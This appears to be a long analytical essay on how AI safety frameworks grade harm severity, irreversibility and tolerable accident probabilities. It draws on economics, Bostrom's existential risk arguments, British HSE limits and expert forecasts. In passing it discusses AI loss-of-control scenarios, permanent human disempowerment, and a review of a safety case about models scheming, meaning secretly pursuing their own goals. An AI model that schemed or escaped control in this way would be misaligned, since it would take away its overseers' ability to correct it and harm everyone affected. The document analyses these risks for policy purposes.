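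The top level covers a smaller range of death tolls than any other, so it is hardly open-ended on that measure. It still combines outcomes with very different prospects of recovery. Its descriptions include a world war, the collapse of civilisation, and AI that can "robustly disempower humanity". A war that killed 600 million people would get the same level as extinction, even if the world were recovering.

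Wisakanto and colleagues also combine severity with likelihood in a matrix of risk levels from 0 to 9. A harm of severity level 6 with a chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 million has a risk level of 6, as does a harm of severity level 3 with a chance between 1 and 10 per cent. At the lower limits, the expected deaths are five and seven respectively. In the British matrix, greater severity cannot offset lower likelihood in this way.

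*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting the harm doesn't require repairing the damage already done, which the paper compares to stopping a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up.

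The proposal has three categories. "Deviation" is easy to contain, "Bounded" loss of control is difficult but possible to contain, and "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. To place scenarios on the axes, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They used the same dollar estimate for both axes, so each scenario's severity equals its persistence. The chart therefore can't show a disaster that is enormous but brief, or a small one that can't be stopped.

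The paper acknowledges that money is an imperfect measure and that the boundaries are inexact. The Bounded category runs from $1.4 billion to about $550 trillion, so its upper limit is nearly 400,000 times its lower one. The paper also leaves out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain, although it is the clearest case in which a harm's persistence doesn't match its economic damage.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) scores irreversibility separately from severity. Its framework helps officials decide whether an AI incident needs an international response, and it assesses irreversibility in four steps: containing the incident, regaining control, restoring the technical systems, and restoring society. If a model corrupted a country's electoral roll, officials might complete the first three steps by stopping it within hours and restoring the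 files from a backup within days, but fail the fourth because the public never regained trust in the result.

This check can matter even when the harm is below the severity threshold, because permanent damage in one country that affects others can still count towards an international response. Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework on only ten incidents, but irreversibility was one of the reasons for escalating two of them, both cases of manipulation: a Russian-funded influence campaign and the poisoning of training data. Their severity scale still ends at level 5, "catastrophic". So does the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, which has no separate grade for an "existential threat to humanity".

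Reversibility is easiest to score for individual actions by AI agents. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an action partly by whether the computer system has an operation that restores its previous state. Writing a draft without sending it passes this test, while deleting data from a database that keeps no earlier versions fails. A program can check this because software, unlike a society, has a known set of operations.

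*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, each needing its own evidence, and doesn't rank them. Its definition of disempowerment applies even if people survive and prosper. Keeping the endpoints separate avoids weighing deaths against lost freedom, but it gives a company no score to compare with a threshold.

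None of the four company frameworks uses any of these scales, and outside reviewers have had to supply their own definitions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or more than $1 billion in economic damage. Under OpenAI's floor of thousands of deaths, Google DeepMind would have had to rule out fewer outcomes.

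## Is irreversibility a separate kind of severity?

Two of the scales from outside the AI companies distinguish irreversible harm from reversible harm. The US military's safety standard puts irreversible environmental damage one category above reversible damage, and Gomez and colleagues score irreversibility separately from severity. An AI company that copied them would need a reason to count permanence in addition to the size of a loss. Economists and philosophers have offered several reasons, which lead to different scales.

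### Lost options

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let loggers clear an ancient redwood forest, and doesn't yet know how much people will value the forest in twenty years. It can still allow logging later if it keeps the forest now, but it can't get the forest back once it is cleared. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this choice in 1974, as Sunstein recounts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). They concluded that a planner should lower the expected benefits of logging to account for the choices it rules out. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result for a ring road through the public forests around Paris. Planners who treat uncertain benefits as if they were certain to equal their average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they aren't averse to risk.

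The argument has three premises: future costs and benefits are uncertain, at least one option is irreversible, and better information will come with time. If all three hold, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

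A made-up example shows how much difference this can make. Releasing an AI model earns 10 now. In the next period it earns another 10 with probability 0.9, or causes a loss of 120 with probability 0.1. By then the developer knows which case holds.

| Choice | Now | Next period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model irreversibly | 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 = −3 | 7 |
| Wait, then release it only if it is safe | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
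| Release it now and undo the release in time if it is unsafe | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 19 |

Waiting is worth 9 and the irreversible release is worth 7, because a developer who waits gives up an immediate 10 but avoids a one-in-ten chance of losing 120. The irreversible release still passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since 7 is more than zero. A release that the developer can undo is worth 19, which is 10 more than waiting, the best plan without the ability to undo. The developer should therefore be willing to give up as much as 10 for that ability.

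*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two quantities that economists call "option value". Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the developer waits. In the example it is 9, because a developer that waited and learned nothing would face an average loss of 3 from releasing, and so would never release. The other measure, named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is the net gain from waiting, which is 9 − 7, or 2.

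Quasi-option value doesn't measure how severe the loss is. Learning would still be worth 9 if the possible loss were 12 million instead of 120, because the uninformed developer wouldn't release in either case. Under the ordinary test, immediate release is acceptable for losses below 190, but waiting is better for losses above 100, so counting lost options changes the decision on immediate release only for losses between 100 and 190. The ordinary test would already rule out releasing a model with a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation.

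Delay can do irreversible harm too. If a model would speed up work on a cancer drug, some patients will die while the developer waits. Sunstein makes a similar point about climate policy: a country that builds nuclear plants to cut emissions takes on new irreversible risks and can't recover the construction money. The developer may also learn nothing by waiting, if the model's dangers appear only when people use it. In the example, waiting stops being the better plan once there is more than a 22 per cent chance that the developer learns nothing from it or permanently loses its market. Regulators can seldom work out such figures. As Sunstein (2024) notes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes the losses from delay hard to calculate.

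A developer can avoid part of this problem by learning from a release that it can still withdraw. But the 19 in the table assumes that the developer would actually withdraw the model. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued in an environmental case that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once they have built it, so a choice that is reversible on paper may not be reversible in practice. A developer could be just as reluctant to withdraw a model with millions of paying users. Severity does matter here, because a larger possible loss requires a more reliable way to undo the release. In the example, a release with an imperfect means of withdrawal still beats waiting unless withdrawal would fail more than 83 per cent of the time. If the possible loss were 12,000, withdrawal could fail at most once in 120 attempts.

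Flexibility can also be a disadvantage. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. A company that can revise its safety thresholds at any time can relax them when a competitor gets ahead.

The result is also strongest for all-or-nothing choices. When planners decide how much to commit, the prospect of learning more isn't always a reason to commit less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it is a reason in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

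### Lost future

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everybody. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit himself believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes the passage and puts numbers on what the survivors could still have. The argument needs these premises:

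- The survivors of the 99 per cent war can rebuild, and after the other war there is nobody to do so.
- Humanity could otherwise have lasted a very long time, since the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.
- A future life counts for as much as a present one.

If a billion people can live on Earth throughout that time, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Killing everybody would cause 83 million more deaths than killing 99 per cent of people, but it would also prevent all those future lives, which number about 120 million times as many. On a base-10 logarithmic scale of deaths, a 99 per cent loss is at 9.91 and extinction is at 9.92. If the scale also counts lost future lives, extinction moves to 16.

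This boundary depends on whether humanity can recover, and the death toll matters only because it affects the chance of recovery. If the survivors of the 99 per cent war never rebuilt, humanity would lose most of the future it would lose through extinction. Bostrom also counts outcomes in which nobody needs to die. One is permanent stagnation, for example under a stable world regime that blocks further progress. Another is a technologically advanced future that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". A permanent loss of self-government could fall under either description.

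Bostrom's grid updates the chart of scope and intensity from *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It distinguishes harms that affect many generations from harms that affect all, or almost all, future generations. An existential risk has to affect almost all future generations and be "crushing", Bostrom's newer word for "terminal". The grid also includes the loss of one beetle species, a harm that outlasts a generation but that people would barely notice.

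Some philosophers reject the premise that future lives count equally. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist don't miss anything. Extinction is then worse than the 99 per cent war by 83 million deaths, about 1 per cent of the toll, and hardly needs its own grade. Bostrom replies that extinction is bad for other reasons too. The philosopher Robert Adams, for instance, based ethics partly on a commitment to humanity's future as a shared project, which extinction would end. People may also have a duty to pass on what they inherited. These reasons make extinction worse than its death toll alone would make it, but they don't justify multiplying that toll by a million. The objection applies less to permanent disempowerment, which harms people who are alive when it happens.

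Others doubt that the future is so large. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre considers a model in which the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. If this century is worth *v* and each later century is worth *v* more than the one before, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*/*r*. If all centuries are worth *v*, it is worth only *fv*. With a risk of 20 per cent per century, eliminating this century's risk would be worth five times the value of this century under the first assumption, because humanity probably wouldn't last long anyway. Anyone who argues that extinction is both very likely and astronomically bad has to address this result.

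The case for ranking extinction far above mass casualties depends heavily on the danger being temporary, which is a forecast about the far future that nobody can check. Bostrom thinks a technologically mature civilisation might face little risk, because a disaster on one planet couldn't destroy its colonies on others and it would have few dangerous technologies left to discover. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one. Humanity could then expect to last about 10,000 centuries if it survived this one, so eliminating this century's risk would be worth about 2,000 centuries, even if all centuries had the same value.

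Philosophers also disagree about whether a long future would be good. James Lenman has argued that it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, as long as it doesn't happen too soon. Bostrom accepts that our present ideas about value may be confused, and argues that humanity should therefore keep its options open until people know more. This is Arrow and Fisher's argument applied to the whole species. It counts against permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, because disempowered people who discovered a better way to live could no longer choose it.

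### Ruin

Small risks of entering a state that nobody can leave add up over repeated decisions. If each of *n* independent decisions has a chance *p* of leading to such a state, the chance of reaching it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose that developers release 30 frontier models a year and that each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing permanent disempowerment. The chance that this happens within ten years is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26 per cent.

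The risk of recoverable disasters accumulates in the same way, but people can repair the damage, learn from it and keep the benefits of the other models. An end state takes away those benefits too. A committee that considered one release at a time might approve all 300, each for a good reason, without ever considering the combined risk of 26 per cent.

In principle, irreversibility doesn't need its own category, because a proper estimate of a loss already includes all the benefits that people would have enjoyed afterward. Ruin is then just a very large loss. But a severity scale can't reflect that estimate if its top grade starts at a few thousand deaths and has no upper limit.

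The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that this type of model is perfectly safe and a 1 per cent chance that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, each release has a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The first release still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, but the total chance over 300 releases is only about 1 per cent, because if the models are dangerous, the disaster will almost certainly come early.

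After 50 releases without a disaster, the second type of model is therefore almost certainly safe, but in the first case the next release is as dangerous as the earlier ones. Sunstein quotes a warning from Nassim Taleb and colleagues that the absence of observed harm "does not show absence of hidden risks", especially when people expose a whole system to something they don't understand. The formula gives a reason to limit the total risk across releases, as long as someone also estimates how far the risks share a common cause.

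### Fat tails

Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts from the fact that scientists can't narrowly limit their estimates of the damage climate change might do. Even after learning from new evidence, they remain uncertain enough about how the climate works to leave a fat tail of possible losses. Weitzman derives the "dismal theorem" from this. As Nordhaus (2010) summarises it, under certain conditions society's expected loss from rare, extreme events is indefinitely large, and economists can't apply standard cost-benefit analysis.

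A simple example shows how the expected loss can be infinite. Suppose welfare is −1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a share of today's. Welfare is then −10 if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and −100 if it falls to a hundredth. Suppose also that each tenfold fall is a tenth as likely as the one before. Every tenfold band then adds the same amount to the expected loss, and there are infinitely many bands before consumption reaches zero, so the expected loss is infinite. The loss curve in the earlier insurance example had the same pattern, and its total was finite only because we assumed a maximum loss.

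Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on how strongly society dislikes risk. In the simple version, the total would be finite if each tenfold fall were a hundredth as likely as the one before, or if welfare had a lowest possible value. Anyone who counts extinction as the loss of 8.3 billion lives, or even 10¹⁶, has set such a value, so the theorem doesn't apply. The infinite loss depends on an assumption about how bad the worst outcome is, so the theorem can't be evidence for that assumption.

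Weitzman (2009) responded to Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, and the debate continued for years. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics. One of those ideas is that a fat tail can easily outweigh discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later losses, even if no loss is infinite. The worst outcomes can therefore dominate a decision even if they are both unlikely and distant.

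This is a good reason to keep grading harms above a few thousand deaths, but a weaker reason to grade irreversibility separately. A financial collapse could cost $100 trillion, an extreme loss, and the world might still recover in thirty years.

### Is everything irreversible?

In one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. Sunstein gives the example of Jones, who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never get that afternoon back. Even losses that are permanent in a more ordinary sense may not matter much. For example, an extracted wisdom tooth doesn't grow back, but its loss is too minor to require a special policy.

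Permanence alone can't justify a high severity grade. Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a matter of degree, since the practical question is usually how much restoration would cost. Loggers can replant many forests at a cost, but nobody can bring back people killed by air pollution.

On this account, irreversibility makes a serious harm worse but doesn't make a trivial harm serious. American courts apply a similar idea when they decide whether to halt a project before a full hearing. The plaintiff has to show that serious, irreparable harm is likely, and judges weigh that harm against the harm that halting the project would cause. Some appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in 1987, although it accepted that such damage is often permanent and that money can seldom make up for it. Even the courts that used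 the presumption made exceptions, for instance if blocking a logging road would let diseased trees infect whole forests.

Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility comes closer to making it a separate kind of severity. On this view, some losses are qualitatively different from money and from each other. People whose country loses its last tigers wouldn't regard any payment, however large, as a replacement. He thinks this conception fits the extinction of species best, while option value fits climate change better. Permanently losing self-government seems more like extinction, because few people would consider higher incomes an adequate substitute for ever having a say again.

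But something can be irreplaceable without being infinitely valuable. People will give up only so much to protect a beach or keep a friendship. An assessor who takes this view seriously should report the loss of self-government separately from deaths and financial losses, but may still weigh it against other things.

### Three designs

A company could build irreversibility into its scale by adding another grade at the top, a second axis, or a veto that no benefit can outweigh. The table applies each design to three cases: a pandemic like COVID-19, a permanent loss of human control in which nobody dies, and the extinction of an obscure beetle that little else depends on.

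| Design | COVID-scale pandemic | Permanent disempowerment without deaths | Extinction of a minor species |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more grade, for unrecoverable outcomes | Below the new grade | In the new grade, unless the grade requires deaths | In the new grade too, unless the grade has a minimum size |
| Second axis, for recovery | Very large but mostly recoverable | Permanent, with a size that depends on what the scale counts | Permanent but tiny |
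| Veto on unrecoverable outcomes | No veto, so costs and benefits decide | Forbidden, however unlikely | Forbidden too, unless the veto has a minimum size |

An extra grade for irreversible harm is the easiest design to use, but its results depend almost entirely on how the grade is defined. An essay from the funder Coefficient Giving puts events that kill hundreds of millions of people at Level 1 and human extinction at Level 2. This separates an extreme pandemic from extinction, but leaves no level for peaceful disempowerment. If the top grade covered every permanent loss instead, the loss of the beetle would outrank COVID-19. The definition therefore has to require both permanence and a drastic loss for humanity as a whole, as Bostrom's does. Even then, the grade requires a yes-or-no judgement on a matter of degree. A 10,000-year dark age from which people eventually recovered would get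 the same lower grade as a disaster they repaired in five years.

A second axis lets an assessor record those two disasters differently. It might run from recovery within a few years, through recovery over generations, to no recovery. For COVID-19, the assessor would have to specify that the axis measures whether society recovers, since the deaths are permanent.

If the size axis measures only deaths, permanent disempowerment and the beetle's extinction get identical scores for both size and recovery, because both are permanent and kill nobody. Bostrom's grid avoids this by measuring how badly a harm affects people's lives, so disempowerment can count as "crushing" and the beetle's extinction as barely noticeable. This requires a moral judgement about how bad lost freedom is, which a body count would have avoided.

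The veto resembles the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Sunstein explains that John Rawls thought the rule reasonable only when nobody can assign probabilities, the chooser cares little about gaining more than the safe option provides, and the alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with two gambles, one that brings either $100 or a bullet and another that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would be wise to take the second.

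For AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein argues that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In *Maximin* (2019), he calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though he finds it more attractive when risks have fat tails or nobody can assign probabilities. He also points out that two standard examples used by the rule's supporters, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

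Sunstein defends the rule against the common complaint that it assumes infinite aversion to risk, because the rule is meant for cases in which people don't know the probabilities that the complaint presupposes. But instead of a strict veto, he would have regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people give up by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without assigning probabilities.

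A veto at any probability would also forbid almost everything. Bostrom notes that some existential risk always remains, if only from a remote accident of physics, so people who planned only for the worst case would assume extinction was coming and enjoy the time left. He proposes, as a rule of thumb, maximising the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Unlike a veto, this rule can be used to choose between options that are all dangerous. Suppose that releasing a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing permanent disempowerment, while withholding it has a two-in-a-million chance of leading to extinction because the model would have helped to stop an engineered pandemic. A veto forbids both choices, but Bostrom's rule favours release.

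The second axis handles the three cases best, as long as the size axis includes harms other than deaths. A company could keep the simplicity of an extra grade by reserving its strictest rules for harms that are both drastic and permanent. Those rules would not cover an escaped model that engineers eventually shut down if the world could repair the damage, but they would cover one that permanently ended people's power to govern themselves, even if it cost less in dollars.

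## What probability of a larger catastrophe is tolerable?

A company that graded harms by size and by the prospects of recovery would still have to decide what probability of each grade to accept, because every release carries some risk. Regulators of chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear power set limits on the probability of accidents, and they usually require larger accidents to be rarer. They designed these limits for accidents that kill tens, hundreds or thousands of people. If the same rules were extended to an accident that killed everyone, the permitted probabilities would be too small for anyone to check, and published estimates of the danger from AI are millions of times higher.

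### Fifty deaths, once in 5,000 years

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and one in the bottom region is so small that HSE seldom asks for further precautions. A risk in the middle region is tolerable if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. For a member of the public, the middle region runs from a one-in-a-million to a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year.

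HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people has an estimated chance of more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. After the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, and HSE turned that judgement into a general criterion. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so any use of it for AI is only an illustration. The criterion is not obsolete, since HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its advice for sites with major accident hazards, still lists the 2001 document.

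Engineers compare a site with a limit like this by drawing an F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people. Insurers' exceedance probability curves do the same for financial losses. Suppose a plant has only two possible accidents, one with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 60 people and one with a 1-in-50,000 yearly chance of killing 200. The yearly chance of 50 or more deaths is the sum of the two, about 1 in 8,300, so the plant meets HSE's criterion.

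Whether the larger accident is rare enough depends on how fast the limit falls as the number of deaths grows. HSE gives only the one point and refers readers elsewhere for ways to extend it. If the limit is a straight line on logarithmic axes, its slope settles the matter:

- At a slope of −1, ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. A line through HSE's point has the formula F = 0.01 ÷ N, which allows 200 deaths at 1 in 20,000 a year. The plant passes.
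- At a slope of −2, ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. The formula is F = 0.5 ÷ N², which allows 200 deaths at 1 in 80,000 a year. The plant fails.

A slope of −1 gives each death the same weight however many people die together, because N × F is constant along the line. A slope of −2 expresses an aversion to large accidents, because it treats 1,000 deaths in one explosion as much worse than 1,000 deaths in separate explosions. British regulators share some of this aversion. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* tells inspectors to consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they judge whether a precaution is worth its cost, but it doesn't specify a slope.

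Aviation instead sets a probability limit for each grade of severity. A compilation on the forum LessWrong, *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, lists the American figures for aircraft failures per hour of flight. A "minor" failure never has to be rarer than about 1 in 100,000, a "major" one than 1 in 10 million, or a "hazardous" one than 1 in a billion. A "catastrophic" failure must be rarer than 1 in a billion. Each step from minor to hazardous makes the limit a hundred times stricter. The catastrophic grade has no upper limit on severity, but this matters little for a single aircraft, which carries a limited number of people.

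### Extending the line to everyone

The table extends HSE's point in both ways.

| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit at slope −1 | Yearly limit at slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | About 1.3 in a trillion | About 8 in 10²¹ |

The choice of slope changes the tolerable probability 20-fold at 1,000 deaths and 160-million-fold at 8 billion. Regulators disagree even at 1,000 deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey that found acceptable yearly limits for that toll ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The threshold for an unacceptable chance was 1 in 10,000 under British rules for transporting dangerous substances and 1 in a billion under Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations.

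No record of safe operation could be long enough to show that a risk meets the limits at the bottom of the table. If an event hasn't happened in *n* years, we can be 95 per cent confident that its yearly chance is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Confirming HSE's 1 in 5,000 would therefore take 15,000 years at one plant, or 15 years at a thousand similar plants. There is only one humanity, so records of human survival can't be pooled in this way, and confirming 1.3 in a trillion would take about 2.4 trillion years without an extinction, roughly 170 times the age of the universe.

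Engineers can calculate a risk they can't observe. If three safeguards fail independently, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in a year when it is needed, the chance that all three fail in such a year is one in a trillion. But the calculation is only as reliable as its assumptions. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the engineers have missed something, such as a fault that disables all three safeguards, and that the yearly risk is then 1 in 1,000. This possibility adds a yearly risk of 1 in a million, which is 800,000 times the slope −1 limit for 8 billion deaths. To support a claim of one in a trillion, the engineers would need the chance that they missed something to be no more than about 1 in a billion.

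Even a verifiable limit would not reflect the chance of recovery. A disaster that killed 8 billion people would leave about 300 million survivors, who might rebuild. The slope −1 limit for extinction is only about 4 per cent stricter than the limit for that disaster, and the slope −2 limit about 7 per cent stricter. If the count included the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's argument, the slope −1 limit for extinction would fall to 1 in 10¹⁸ a year.

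HSE acknowledges part of this problem. It notes that comparing such risks may require weighting features like the fear of harming future generations "in an irreversible way", and that there are no generally agreed weights. It also thinks society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are. A sloping line can't express that view, because it allows any death toll at a low enough frequency.

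### Proposals for AI

Researchers have proposed several ways to set numerical limits for AI, but have mostly left others to choose the numbers. Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept. One of their examples is a rule that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points, but they don't specify X or Y. A threshold can consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity, so it could be stricter for larger harms. They note that regulators usually set limits for deaths in this way.

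*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set their capability thresholds. A company would choose an acceptable risk, trace the steps from a model's abilities to the harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk became too high. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to trace those steps and estimate the risk. Analysts draw a tree of events, give each branch a probability, and compare the resulting yearly risk with the tolerance set by an organisation or regulator.

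Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon that would kill 1,000 people. Without AI, 10 per cent of them obtain the materials, 5 per cent of those make the agent, and 2 per cent of those manage to release it. This gives 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.002 attacks a year. A model that doubled the chance of making the agent would add another 0.002, or one extra attack every 500 years. That is 200 times the slope −1 limit for 1,000 deaths.

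The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. Even if each of the three percentages is wrong by a factor of three, the added risk is between about 1 in 13,500 and 1 in 19 a year, which is still higher than 1 in 100,000.

To stay within the limit borrowed from chemical plants, the model could raise the chance of making the agent from 5 per cent to no more than 5.025 per cent. Companies measure such help in uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary sources. Detecting so small a difference would take millions of participants, so in practice the limit would forbid any help that a study could detect.

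*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that companies eventually express their tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. Until they can measure both, it recommends that they describe severity through scenarios and attach a probability to each. Companies could then treat extinction differently from mass casualties. A single limit on the product would not allow this, because it treats a 1-in-100,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1-in-100-million chance of a million deaths as equal. This corresponds to a slope of −1 on a log-log plot of probability against severity.

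Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, cover a wider range of harms, including discrimination and mass unemployment. They recommend grading deaths in bands such as 0–10 and 11–100, and matching each level of severity with a likelihood. Their example range ends at 10 million deaths, fewer than half the excess deaths from COVID-19. Their own thresholds contain no probabilities. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and technical manuals, and they use the placeholders "x%" and "y%" when illustrating a numerical rule.

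Raman and colleagues' most practical advice is to run a larger study when the margin of error in an uplift study includes the threshold. For example, if a model raises novices' success by 4 percentage points, with a margin from −3 to 11, and the threshold is 8, the model passes if the company uses the average result but fails if it uses the upper end of the margin. The researchers would also set thresholds well below the dangerous level, perhaps halfway to a human expert's ability for models whose weights anyone can download.

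They also write that intolerable risks are "absolute" and that no benefit could justify them. Unlike the veto on unrecoverable outcomes, this applies to a level of risk, which depends partly on likelihood. For instance, they accept that a novice's access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of using it. Without a probability limit, a company can't tell whether that chance is low enough.

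The matrix proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues comes closest to a numerical scale, but it only ranks risks, and a regulator would still have to decide which levels to forbid. Companies have not adopted numerical limits either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google's framework 0 per cent on stating its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that the field still mostly uses capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk.

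### What forecasters expect

The newest estimates that separate levels of severity come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI advances slowly and 10 per cent if it advances rapidly. In the rapid case, experts attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. The survey didn't report a separate figure for extinction, so the table takes that figure from the institute's 2022 tournament.

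The table also includes an estimate by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The yearly figures spread each estimate evenly over its period, although the danger could be concentrated in a few years.

| Outcome | Estimate | Yearly chance | Limit at slope −1 |
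|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (experts, 2026) | 62% by 2050 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 5,000 |
| A tenth of humanity dead, slow progress (experts, 2026) | 2% by 2100 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 83 billion |
| A tenth of humanity dead, rapid progress (experts, 2026) | 10% by 2100 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 83 billion |
| Extinction (superforecasters, 2022) | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 830 billion |
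| Extinction (Hubinger, 2026) | Over 10% in ten years | Over 1 in 95 | 1 in 830 billion |

Even in the slow case, the experts' estimate of the probability that a tenth of humanity dies is higher than the probability HSE allows for the death of 50 people near a chemical plant. Their estimate is about 22 million times the slope −1 limit for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

The comparison is unfair to any single company, because HSE's criterion applies to one site and these forecasts cover every AI developer in the world. But if 1,000 models shared the slow-progress risk equally, each would still exceed the limit by a factor of 22,000. A better objection is that the limit is unreasonably strict when extended so far beyond the death toll for which HSE set it. A kilometre-wide asteroid hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years and would very probably kill more than a million people.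 The slope −1 limit for that many deaths is 1 in 100 million a year, so natural risk already exceeds it by a factor of at least 200.

The superforecasters' estimate is about 40 million times too high for humanity as a whole, but it could be tolerable under HSE's limits for individuals. Extinction kills everybody, so a 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of extinction is also each person's yearly chance of dying that way. This is within HSE's tolerable region for members of the public, provided that the developers have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. A company that reported only the risk to an average user could therefore make a risk of extinction look like an ordinary industrial risk.

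Other surveys use categories that are harder to compare with a limit. Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With practical safeguards in place, five risks still exceeded 10 per cent, including dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that such a level would be "intolerable" under many risk frameworks. But the catastrophic grade in Saeri and colleagues' survey also includes purely financial losses, so we can't tell how far the experts' figures exceed any limit on deaths.

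All these numbers are opinions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of "doom" as high as 99.99 per cent, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun considers any figure a wild guess. The estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a mean of 50.5 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before the event, about three times the mean among AI researchers. People who attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried about it than most.

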